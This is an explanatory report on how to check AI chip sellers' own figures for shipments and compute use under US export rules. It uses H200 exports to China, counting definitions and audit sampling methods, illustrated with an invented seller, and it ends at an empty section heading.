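# Checking a Seller's Own Reports of AI Chip Shipments and Cloud Compute Use

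## Who reports chip shipments and compute use, and why the seller's word needs checking

AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, are processors built for training and running AI models. Investors, governments and researchers want to know how many of these chips exist, where they are and how much computing their users get from them. Most of this information comes from the companies that sell the chips or rent out computing on them. Checking it means comparing it with records or measurements that the reporting company did not produce, such as a foundry's invoice, a customs filing, a count of the chips in a data centre or a power meter reading.

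The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, opened the way for sellers to win licences to export H200-class chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other conditions, the total must stay within half of what US customers have received. The applicant supplies the US figure, so a firm that earns money on every chip it sells in China also supplies the count that determines how many it may sell there. The rule requires an independent US laboratory to test samples from each shipment and certify that the chips are no faster than the application claims, but it names no independent party to check the number of chips. BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the application, by whatever methods it sees fit.

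None of this implies that Nvidia miscounts, but its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department has investigated over possible smuggling, show that even a true assurance can leave questions unanswered. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe* (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of accelerator Nvidia makes). Nvidia also said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Bloomberg then found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that date, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. These accounts need not contradict each other, because other companies also sell servers containing Nvidia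 chips, and a count of the chips at known sites leaves out any that never reached them. Outsiders still had only Nvidia's word that its count was complete. In mid-November, Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) noted that nobody had accused Huang or Nvidia of illegal sales.

### The records a chip leaves behind

Tarnwick is an invented chip seller whose figures are used in the examples below. One of its accelerators passes through perhaps eight parties between design and final use, and nearly every transfer creates records in at least two offices.

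| Step | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick designs the chip and orders production | Purchase orders, production forecasts | Tarnwick, foundry |
| Foundry makes the bare chips on silicon wafers | Wafer counts, invoices | Foundry, Tarnwick |
| Packaging plant joins chip and memory, then tests the result | Counts of good and scrapped units, serial numbers | Packaging plant, Tarnwick |
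| Server maker builds chips into servers | Parts lists that tie chip to server, invoices, warranty entries | Server maker |
| Distributor and reseller pass the server on | Purchase orders, invoices, statements of end use | Each firm, for its own purchases and sales |
| Carrier takes it across a border | Export filing, air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | Exporter, carrier, government agencies |
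| Data centre installs it | Receiving report, inventory log, rack map | Data centre operator |
| Cloud customer rents it | Contract, bills, logs of jobs | Cloud provider, in part the customer |

No one has a complete record of chip shipments. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells to some end customers directly, while others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte, or through distributors. The few large distributors rarely deal with end customers and sell instead to many small resellers around the world, at which point the chip designer's own records end. Governments receive other parts of the record. The US export filing goes to BIS, the Census Bureau and customs but is never made public, and foundries send BIS quarterly reports with details of certain chip designers they work for.

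Records are weakest at the end of the supply chain, because export filings show the total shipped over the years but not what is in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, though data centres with one special kind of BIS authorisation must keep them and report twice a year. Documents can also be forged at any step, but altering one firm's invoice leaves the copy in the other firm's files unchanged. Reconciliation, which means matching two sets of records that should agree and explaining every difference, depends on that second copy.

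### Units

A *shipment* is the transfer of a chip, or of a server containing it, from a seller to a buyer. If Tarnwick sells a chip to a server maker, which then sells the finished server to a data centre, the chip has shipped twice. Anyone who quotes a number of shipments therefore has to state which transfer it counts.

US export rules measure a chip's peak speed as *total processing performance* (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on, at whichever length gives the highest result. If Tarnwick's chip peaks at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips, so 750 of these chips have an aggregate TPP of 12 million, the threshold in a BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access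 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same conversion, about 750 chips, for Nvidia's H100 and H200.

TPP describes what a chip could do, while the work it does is counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Tarnwick's chip running at peak speed for an hour would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP (10^15 a second for 3,600 seconds). Cloud providers bill by the *accelerator-hour*, one chip allocated to a customer for one hour. A customer who rents an eight-chip server for a day pays for 192 accelerator-hours even if the server sits idle. Estimating the work from the bill requires *utilization*, the share of peak speed that a job achieves. At 40 percent utilization, those 192 hours come to about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

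A checker can get some of this information from the machines themselves, through telemetry and attestation. *Telemetry* is data that chips, servers or power meters send automatically about their identity, location, activity or power draw. For example, a server might transmit its chips' serial numbers and temperatures every minute. Nvidia's opt-in Fleet Intelligence software gathers data of this sort. *Attestation* is a chip's proof of its identity, made with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The checker sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the checker verifies the signature, which a dummy with a copied serial number could not produce.

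### Which way the firm is tempted to err

Investors want growth, so figures meant for them tend to err upward. Tarnwick might count unsold chips in a distributor's warehouse, or a neocloud (a cloud provider that specialises in renting out AI chips) might present reserved hours as hours of use. Figures for investors also focus on money, because that is what investors ask about. Nvidia's quarterly filing reported $7.9 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China for the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 percent of its total, according to Observer. An export official can't tell from that figure which country the chips are in, because it sorts sales by the location of the customer's head office.

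Whether a firm gains by overstating or understating a figure to export authorities depends on the figure. A firm close to a ceiling gains by undercounting whatever the ceiling limits. But when one figure sets the limit on another, as US shipments do for exports to China, the firm gains by overstating the first. If Tarnwick has sold 40,000 accelerators in the United States, it may send 20,000 to China, and every 2,000 US sales it fabricates would let it send another 1,000.

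AI regulators care about how much computing goes into a model, so they mostly give companies a reason to report lower figures. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a training run takes 7.5 million accelerator-hours on Tarnwick chips. At 40 percent utilization, it comes to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. At 35 percent, it comes to 0.95 × 10^25, which is under it. A company could therefore report a total below the threshold by assuming slightly lower utilization, without falsifying the hours, and an engineer could defend either number.

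That last example shows why a checker shouldn't assume guilt just because a figure errs in a direction that suits the firm. An honest mistake or a change in counting rules can look exactly like misreporting, which means giving a figure that the firm knows to be false or misleading. The opposing temptations do help the checker, because a firm that overstates a number to its shareholders and understates it to a regulator has put two versions of the same fact on record, and someone can compare them.

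The law also gives sellers a reason not to find out where their chips end up. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens to chips after a distributor or reseller sells them on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them to a place or user that the export terms do not allow. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS guidance tries to close this gap by requiring exporters to ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. It also forbids them to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. It is hard to tell from outside how well this guidance works against a company that just doesn't try to find out.

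### Four questions about any report

Suppose Tarnwick hands over a list of 40,000 accelerators with serial numbers, addresses and customers. A checker can ask four questions that must be answered separately: whether each item on the list is real, whether the list leaves anything out, whether each chip is at its listed address, and whether its user uses it as listed.

Inspectors can visit a site to check that reported hardware is real, but they can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro set out non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already on their way to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. By this account, the listed servers existed but were elsewhere,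 so inspectors who relied on the stickers would have been wrong about the servers' location as well as the replicas' authenticity.

Chips can be misused even when they are all genuine and where they should be. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even a perfect count of the chips in those countries would not have revealed this use. Detecting it requires the cloud provider's customer and billing records, which the chip seller may never see.

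Omissions are the hardest to find because a checker who samples a seller's list can only pick chips that are on it. If 2 percent of the entries on Tarnwick's list are false, a checker who picks 150 at random and can recognise a false one has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^150). But if every entry is true and Tarnwick has left 800 chips off the list, the checker will find none of them, even by checking all 40,000 entries.

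In its early years, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities one by one, which Avellar and Grunewald count among the reasons it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency afterwards began to use a much broader range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities. The equivalent for chips is to start with evidence from outside the seller's list and check whether the list accounts for it.

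Two Chinese companies named Nvidia equipment in loan paperwork, and one of them pledged a rack of GB300 chips, which sellers may not ship to China without a US licence. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number through a public warranty database to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), a secondhand account of the investigation. It was unclear whether the US had authorised the shipment. Gigabyte said that it complies with the law, and Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed, whose founder it linked to the data centres, had itself diverted anything there. The trace therefore establishes where the rack was and who made it, but not that anyone broke the law. It began with a lender's file that no chip seller had compiled, and sampling from a seller's list could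 not have replaced that file.

### What BIS can do itself

BIS has the legal authority to review exporters' documents and to carry out inspections. Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it reviews the documents, and its size suggests that it can check only a limited number of exporters. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agency head Kessler (2026) put the enforcement unit at 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal 2026, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. If each of those 25 visited one site a week for 50 weeks, they would make 1,250 visits a year, a generous estimate since they have other work. Those visits would have to cover every kind of good under US export control, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Kessler said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that his officials had more leads than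 they could handle.

He asked for 669 enforcement positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad in fiscal 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* puts the request for all of BIS at $450 million and 1,077 positions. Congress enacted $235 million for 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and will set the final figure for 2027. Growth on that scale would be new to the agency. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 585 in 2024. It also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last planned staffing across the bureau in 2016.

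Large fines can make up for some missing inspectors, because they give firms a reason to check themselves. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. The 2025 total, which covers all companies and all goods, is about 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter from customers headquartered in China. No one has shown those sales to be unlawful, so the comparison shows only how large the regulated business is relative to the fines.

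Much of the work therefore falls to private firms. Avellar and Grunewald think it should, because the methods they consider most workable in the near term use companies alongside BIS and need no large increase in government staff. They would like BIS-accredited independent auditors to do part of it, but no accreditation scheme exists yet, so for now the seller does the checking. The January rule has the seller collect its customer's know-your-customer procedures (the checks on who a client is, who owns it and what it will do with the product), and under the November rule BIS expects the seller to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their own clients, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Nvidia responded to the Megaspeed affair by setting up an export control committee, to which its trade compliance team will report,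 according to Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*. The committee may well improve the company's counts, but it does not give anyone outside Nvidia a way to test them.

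## Deciding what counts as a shipment, and the errors that follow from unclear counting

Two people can count Tarnwick's US shipments from the same invoices without error and get totals that differ by thousands, because the totals depend on several choices that must be made before counting. Most published figures leave at least one of those choices unspecified.

### What a counting rule has to settle

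An accelerator starts as a *die*, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The packaging plant combines one or more dies with memory to make a *package*, which is what most people mean by a chip. Server makers mount packages on boards, often eight to a board, and sell finished servers or whole racks. "5,000 units" could therefore mean 5,000 packages, or 40,000 if the seller's system lists eight-chip servers. Firms along the supply chain often use different units because each counts what it sells.

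The rule must also specify which event counts as a shipment. Accountants usually record revenue when control of the goods passes to the buyer. If the buyer is a distributor, that can happen months before any data centre receives the chip. That timing suits investors, but an export official would rather know when the chip reached its user, which the seller may be unable to say.

Location is harder still, because one sale can involve several countries. An American cloud company might have its Singapore subsidiary pay for chips that go to a data centre in Malaysia, where customers in Japan rent them. The seller could defensibly record the sale under any of the four countries.

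A cut-off date matters most when someone compares two totals. Suppose 1,500 Tarnwick chips leave the warehouse on 29 September and arrive on 6 October. Tarnwick can count them in either quarter if it uses the same rule for every sale. But if it counts US sales on dispatch and Chinese sales on arrival, chips in transit will be included only in the US total.

Chips that move more than once also complicate the count. When Tarnwick replaces a failed accelerator, its delivery log shows two shipments for one working chip. A refund leaves the original delivery in the log, and a customer's resale creates another transfer that Tarnwick may never hear about. The table shows how these counting choices affect a total that starts with every accelerator Tarnwick has invoiced to a US address.

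| Step | Chips | US count | Half of the US count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with invoices to US addresses | | 46,000 | 23,000 |
| Remove chips that went to US customers' sites abroad | −5,000 | 41,000 | 20,500 |
| Add chips invoiced abroad that went to US data centres | +2,000 | 43,000 | 21,500 |
| Remove chips still in distributors' warehouses | −1,800 | 41,200 | 20,600 |
| Remove warranty replacements | −700 | 40,500 | 20,250 |
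| Remove chips that customers returned for a refund | −500 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Both 46,000 and 40,000 are honest counts. If Tarnwick may export half of its US total to China, the choice between them changes its export limit by 3,000 chips. One of the adjustments raises the count, so if a seller makes only the corrections that help it, a checker should ask about the others.

### How the January 2026 rule counts

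For the January 2026 rule's 50 percent cap on exports to China and Macau, the applicant reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for end use there. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined some technical terms in the rule's notes, such as two kinds of bandwidth, but it did not define "unit" or "shipped".

"End use in the United States" seems to exclude a chip that an American company installs in Ireland. The phrase also appears in the rule's conditions on US supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, agrees in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that those conditions leave out chips installed abroad, but it allows that such a chip might still qualify if it serves US users remotely. If Tarnwick's lawyers read the US count that way, they could put back some of the 5,000 chips that the table's second row removes.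 A smaller ambiguity concerns buyers. BIS asks for units shipped to "commercial customers" but sets the cap by shipments to "customers", so a government laboratory's purchases might belong in one total and not the other.

BIS also described the cap in two ways. The preamble, which explains the rule, compares shipments of "the product" to China with total product shipped for US use, while the binding text compares aggregate TPP. The two measures agree if all the chips have the same TPP. For example, 20,000 Tarnwick chips with a TPP of 16,000 each are half of 40,000 such chips, whether measured by number of chips or by aggregate TPP.

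Counting by TPP and counting by product give different limits when one product name covers chips of different speeds. Suppose that 20,000 of Tarnwick's 40,000 US chips were a slower version with a TPP of 12,000. The US total would be 560 million TPP, and the export ceiling would be 280 million. Tarnwick could then export 17,500 of the fast version or about 23,300 of the slow one, while counting by product would allow 20,000 of either. This could happen with real chips, since Nvidia sells the H200 both as a module and as a slower plug-in card.

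A stricter reading removes the difference. The binding text identifies a commodity by its specifications, including TPP, so each version could have its own ceiling, which would be 10,000 chips in this example. That is probably the better reading, but BIS should confirm it. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, but BIS has not said whether a changed chip starts a new count.

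The US total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so the ceiling rises with US sales and every application needs a new count. BIS did not say how to count chips that it has licensed but the seller has not yet exported. If Tarnwick applied for three licences of 8,000 chips each before exporting any, each application would fall below a ceiling of 20,000, but together they would total 24,000. A checker should therefore add the chips covered by outstanding licences to those already exported.

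BIS has not specified which "relevant elements" of an application it will confirm. It expected the rule to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate covers the application form. Assembling a count of a million chips, with evidence to support it, would take longer.

### Can anyone test the promise not to delay US orders?

The applicant must also certify that its exports will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, objects in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that BIS cannot verify either claim. A US buyer with a late order might complain, but would have to show that an export caused the delay. Foundries have no incentive to report how they allocate capacity. The Center for a New American Security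 (CNAS) doubts that exporters could honestly make the promise. Its *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) cites the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H200, who said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

IFP agrees that BIS supplied no method, and proposes one. BIS would ask the applicant for its order backlog, its prices to Chinese and American customers, and its delivery times over the past 24 months. It would ask TSMC and the memory makers about factory capacity, since the applicant cannot answer for them. On public evidence alone, IFP found little sign that selling existing H200 stock to China would deprive US buyers, but strong evidence that making new H200s would. In March 2026, for instance, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips to meet US demand.

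BIS cannot test the promise with only the information the rule requires from applicants, but saying that it "cannot be tested" at all goes too far. Much of the test depends on private records, such as records of prices. IFP considers an export a diversion from US customers if even one of them would buy the chip at the price offered to China but can't get it. Chinese buyers reportedly paid about $27,000 per H200, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on US online markets, but large American buyers negotiate unpublished discounts.

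Even with full access to the order books, BIS would have to decide what counts as a delay. The rule allows for "normal lead times". If Tarnwick's US customers have waited 40 weeks for the past year, Tarnwick can call 40 weeks normal and report no delays. BIS would need to set a baseline period before it could determine whether any seller was late.

### Where the figure of 890,000 came from

Nvidia and AMD do not publish US shipments by model, so outsiders have had to estimate the ceiling. The best-known estimate, about 890,000, comes from CNAS. It started with the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. CNAS assumed two million of these were H200s, because the H200 entered commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024. It then added AMD's MI325X chips, which it counted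 as equal in computing power to 97,000 H200s.

For the American share, CNAS used Epoch AI's survey of AI supercomputers, which placed 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing in the United States and 11.5 percent in countries other than the US and China. Excluding China, the US share is roughly 85 percent. That share of 2.097 million H200-equivalents is about 1.78 million, and half of that is 890,000.

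If a seller overstated a US count of 1.78 million by 5 percent, or 89,000 chips, it could export another 44,500. At the reported Chinese price, those chips would bring in about $1.2 billion before the 25 percent US tariff on these chips when they are bound for China. An error of that size could happen without fraud, since Tarnwick's invoice count was 15 percent above its strictest count.

Outside estimates are too rough to catch a 5 percent overstatement. IFP used the same Epoch AI total for Hopper sales as CNAS but assumed that 75 percent of the chips were in the US, where CNAS assumed 85 percent. IFP calculated a ceiling of about 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs, or 817,000 chips together, and allowed that the true ceiling could be as high as one million. A US count from 1.63 million to 2 million would fit that range. Using the 75 percent share in CNAS's calculation lowers its ceiling by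 about 105,000, more than twice the effect of the 5 percent overstatement. These estimates could expose a greatly inflated figure, but BIS would need the seller's shipment records to find a 5 percent error.

Others have also repeated the number with the wrong unit. CNAS's 890,000 is in H200-equivalents, a measure of computing power, but *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a later IAPS brief, gives it as 890,000 "GPUs". The MI325X is faster than the H200, so fewer physical chips provide the same computing power. IFP puts AMD's sales at 79,200 MI325Xs, while CNAS puts them at 97,000 H200-equivalents. Using the physical count would lower the ceiling by less than 10,000, but only because AMD's share is small.

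Forecasts of the ceiling need the same care. In its earlier memo, IAPS expected the ceiling to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter. Since the ceiling is half of US shipments, that would require 300,000 new US sales every quarter. IFP estimates combined worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 at 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 23,000 in the fourth. Those sales fit much better with the forecasts from CNAS and IFP, which both expected the ceiling to stay nearly flat.

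### Approved, exported and delivered

The first detailed licensing figures came from Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release of 19 November, that Mast had used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,000 chips, out of 3.4 million requested, to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026.

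That total is just below CNAS's estimate of the ceiling and above IFP's 817,000. It doesn't show that anyone broke the cap, because the cap applies to exports and, on the likelier reading, to each chip model separately. The committee also counted chips, whereas CNAS counted H200-equivalents. But if Nvidia and AMD had used every licence, whether they stayed within the cap would have depended on US totals that no outsider has checked.

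The limits on individual buyers are also unclear. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) described a cap under discussion in March that would also count AMD's chips. Alibaba's approvals came to exactly 75,000, but Tencent's came to 150,000. Officials may have raised the cap, dropped it or treated parts of Tencent as separate buyers, and company totals can't show which.

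Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, none of the H200s had arrived by May, and in July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In the trade press that month, Li (2026) also called deliveries negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China then began to admit some chips under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

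The number of H200s that had gone to China by November depends on what is counted. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries Reuters reporting, based on unnamed sources, that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An official counting licences would start from 879,000, which includes some AMD chips. IAPS treats Hong Kong as part of the area that the January policy covers, so a count of exports on that reading would exceed 600,000, while a count of arrivals on the mainland might come to a few tens of thousands. A comparison of US export filings with mainland import records would therefore show hundreds of thousands of chips missing, even if none had been smuggled.

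Revenue doesn't resolve the matter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says Nvidia did not disclose how much of this came from the H200. If all of it did, that would be about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion at that price, so most of them probably aren't in the $2.4 billion. Nvidia may have recorded the sales in earlier quarters or under another location, or some chips may still have been unsold stock. Only the invoices and title documents could show which of these happened.

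### Nvidia's Blackwell and Singapore figures

Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU. At its developer conference in March 2025, Huang said the company had been wrong to call a Blackwell package one GPU, because it contains two dies. Nvidia had named its rack of 72 Blackwell packages the NVL72. For the next generation, Rubin, it counted dies instead and announced a rack of 72 packages as the NVL144. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages and renamed the Rubin rack the NVL72.

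The change affected sales comparisons too. In Washington in October 2025, Huang compared 4 million Hopper GPUs, sold over that generation's life, with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs that Nvidia had shipped or expected to ship. He mentioned that each Blackwell package held two GPUs. A Hopper package has one die, so the increase is fivefold in dies but two and a half times in packages, from 4 million to 10 million. Counting dies is reasonable, since a second large die adds real computing power, but readers who see the 20 million figure without the explanation may mistake it for the number of packages.

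IFP may have counted dies as packages. It compares Nvidia's stock of 700,000 H200s with a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells. The backlog figure matches one Huang presented in March 2025 for orders from the four largest US cloud companies. If IFP's figure came from that presentation and Huang was counting dies, the backlog was 1.8 million packages.

Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify under the January rule, so the new unit has not affected the 50 percent cap. Measuring by TPP would prevent the problem anyway, as long as the count and the speed refer to the same object. Suppose each package of Tarnwick's next model contains two dies and has a TPP of 32,000. Ten thousand packages have a total TPP of 320 million, but a clerk who multiplies 20,000 dies by the package's TPP will report 640 million.

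Counting shipments by billing address can greatly overstate how much a country receives. In its annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia explained that customers centralised their invoicing there and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

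The second figure clears up that misunderstanding. Nvidia said in August 2025 that more than 99 percent of the data centre computing revenue billed to Singapore that quarter was for customers based in the United States. That doesn't show where the chips went, because an American company can install them in Johor as well as in Texas. By mid-2026 Nvidia was sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, as its $7.9 billion figure for China shows. Unless Nvidia had recalculated the earlier years, a chart joining the old country figures to the new ones would make this change in method look like a change in trade.

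### A model counting statement

A seller can prevent most of these misunderstandings in one paragraph. Tarnwick's might read:

> Tarnwick shipped 40,000 units of its T1 accelerator for end use in the United States from the first commercial delivery on 4 March 2024 to 30 September 2026. A unit is one package, however many dies it holds. Each has a TPP of 16,000, for a total of 640 million. Tarnwick counts a unit when a data centre in the United States signs for it, wherever the invoice went. The total includes 600 units for government customers. It excludes 1,800 units in distributors' warehouses, 700 warranty replacements and 500 units that customers returned. Tarnwick does not subtract units that customers later resell, and knows of 300 that have left the country. By the same date it had exported 12,000 units, or 192 million TPP, to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. It counts these when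 they leave the United States. It holds licences to export another 5,000.

Because the statement gives the size of each exclusion, readers can recalculate the total under another definition. An official who thinks warehouse stock should count can add 1,800, and one who wants to count only commercial customers can subtract 600. Tarnwick deliberately counts a chip for China on departure and a chip for the US on arrival, so that goods in transit can reduce the number it may still export but can't increase it.

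### When the definition changes

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, issued guidance in 2020 on the performance measures that companies publish alongside their accounts. A company that changes how it calculates such a measure should consider disclosing what changed, why, and what effect the change had, and may need to recalculate earlier figures if the change is significant. Under the January rule, BIS requires applicants to explain changes in a chip's specifications but not changes in how they count chips.

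The rule should be firmer for shipment counts. A seller that changes a definition should recalculate every earlier figure that will be compared with or added to the new ones, and publish figures for at least one period under both definitions so that readers can see the size of the change. The US total in the January rule accumulates from the first shipment, so the seller has to recalculate from that shipment onward.

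Suppose Tarnwick counted 32,000 chips by invoice address through the end of 2025, then switched to delivery address and counted 11,000 more in 2026. It would report a total of 43,000. If it had used delivery addresses throughout, it would have counted 29,000 through 2025 and 11,000 in 2026, for a total of 40,000. Both figures in the first sum are correct under their own definitions, but adding them raises the export ceiling by 1,500 chips.

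Sometimes the old records lack the necessary detail, for instance because a distributor never passed on delivery addresses. The seller should then mark a break in the series, give a range for the earlier period and avoid calculating a growth rate across the break. For the export cap, it should use the low end of the range for US shipments. It should also list corrections of mistakes separately from changes of definition. If Tarnwick adopts a new definition in the same month that it discovers it had entered 900 chips twice, a single adjustment for both would hide the double entry, and the checker would not know to ask how it happened.

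## Auditing the seller's shipment records

Once a seller has stated its counting rule, an auditor can test whether its records support the total. The T1 in the model statement is only one of Tarnwick's accelerators. Tarnwick's auditor has to test the company's larger reported total of 1,000,000 units, which covers shipments of all models to all countries in the year to 30 September 2026.

### From the list to the receiving log

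The auditor first asks for the serial number of every chip in the total, along with its model, dispatch date, buyer, delivery address and invoice number. The auditor should watch Tarnwick export this list from the shipping system, because someone may have removed awkward entries from a spreadsheet edited beforehand. The auditor keeps a copy that Tarnwick can't alter and counts the rows. If there are only 996,400, Tarnwick should explain the difference before anyone draws a sample.

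Software can check every row for duplicate and missing serial numbers. A number may appear twice because a customer returned the chip and Tarnwick sold it again, in which case Tarnwick will have issued a credit note between the two invoices. If there is no credit note, the duplicate is either a clerical error or an attempt to inflate the total. Manufacturers don't always number chips consecutively, so the auditor needs the packaging plant's log of issued numbers to find any that are missing. Any number in the log but not on the shipment list should belong to a chip that is in the warehouse, recorded as scrapped, or in Tarnwick's own laboratories.

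After Tarnwick hands over the list, the auditor picks chips from it at random. A seller that knew in advance which chips would be checked could prepare the paperwork for those chips. If 1 percent of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Even if the sample includes none, the list could still contain thousands of false entries, because 1 percent of it is 10,000 chips.

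Auditors need a larger sample of riskier sales. If 5 percent of Tarnwick's chips go through small resellers, the sample of 300 will include only about 15 of those chips. If one in 20 of the resellers' entries is false, 15 checks have a 54 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, and 60 checks have a 95 percent chance.

For each chip in the sample, the auditor follows the paperwork from order to delivery. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to the chain-of-custody checks that certification schemes run on sustainable commodities.

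| Record | What the auditor compares | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer, model and quantity, against the list | Tarnwick altered the sale afterwards or never made it |
| Invoice and payment | The buyer's name, against the account that paid | Someone else is the real customer |
| Export filing and licence | Quantity, destination, end user and export classification | Tarnwick exported more than BIS allowed, or to someone else |
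| Air waybill or bill of lading | Route, weight and number of crates | Part of the shipment went elsewhere |
| Receiving log | Serial number, date and address | The chip never arrived |

An exporter also gets a transaction number from the government's filing system as proof that it filed. BIS can look up the number, but an outside auditor would need BIS's help.

Shipping weights can expose false records because a forger may forget to make them match. Suppose Tarnwick's order, invoice and export filing all list 64 servers for a customer in Malaysia. At 130 kg each, the servers should weigh 8,320 kg, but the waybill shows 2,080 kg, enough for only 16. If Tarnwick sent the other 48 under separate waybills, it can produce them. If it can't, the auditor still has to trace 384 chips, at eight per server.

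Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and expect them to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. They would limit the checks to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. To follow a resold chip, an auditor needs a foreign company's records, which may be impractical to get without an agreement between governments.

Even a complete set of genuine documents may not show where the chips ended up. Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. If the customer received them, an auditor who stopped at the receiving log would have passed the sale, and would have needed to check the site later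 to find out that the servers had been moved.

### From the delivery records back to the list

All of these checks start with chips that Tarnwick chose to list. To find chips it left out, the auditor draws a second sample from records of chips leaving or arriving, such as carriers' collection records, customers' receiving logs and warranty claims, and checks whether each sampled chip is on Tarnwick's list.

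In the earlier case, 800 chips were left off a list of 40,000. If the carriers' records cover all 40,800, a random sample of 150 chips from those records has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the omitted chips.

Sampling from the carriers' records works only if the missing chips are in them, and a seller hiding a shipment is unlikely to use its normal carrier. The auditor should therefore also sample from the packaging plant's dispatch records, because even a chip that Tarnwick sells secretly has to come from a packaging plant. Warranty claims can help reveal smuggled chips after they are sold, since their owners may still want them repaired.

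### Does the stock add up?

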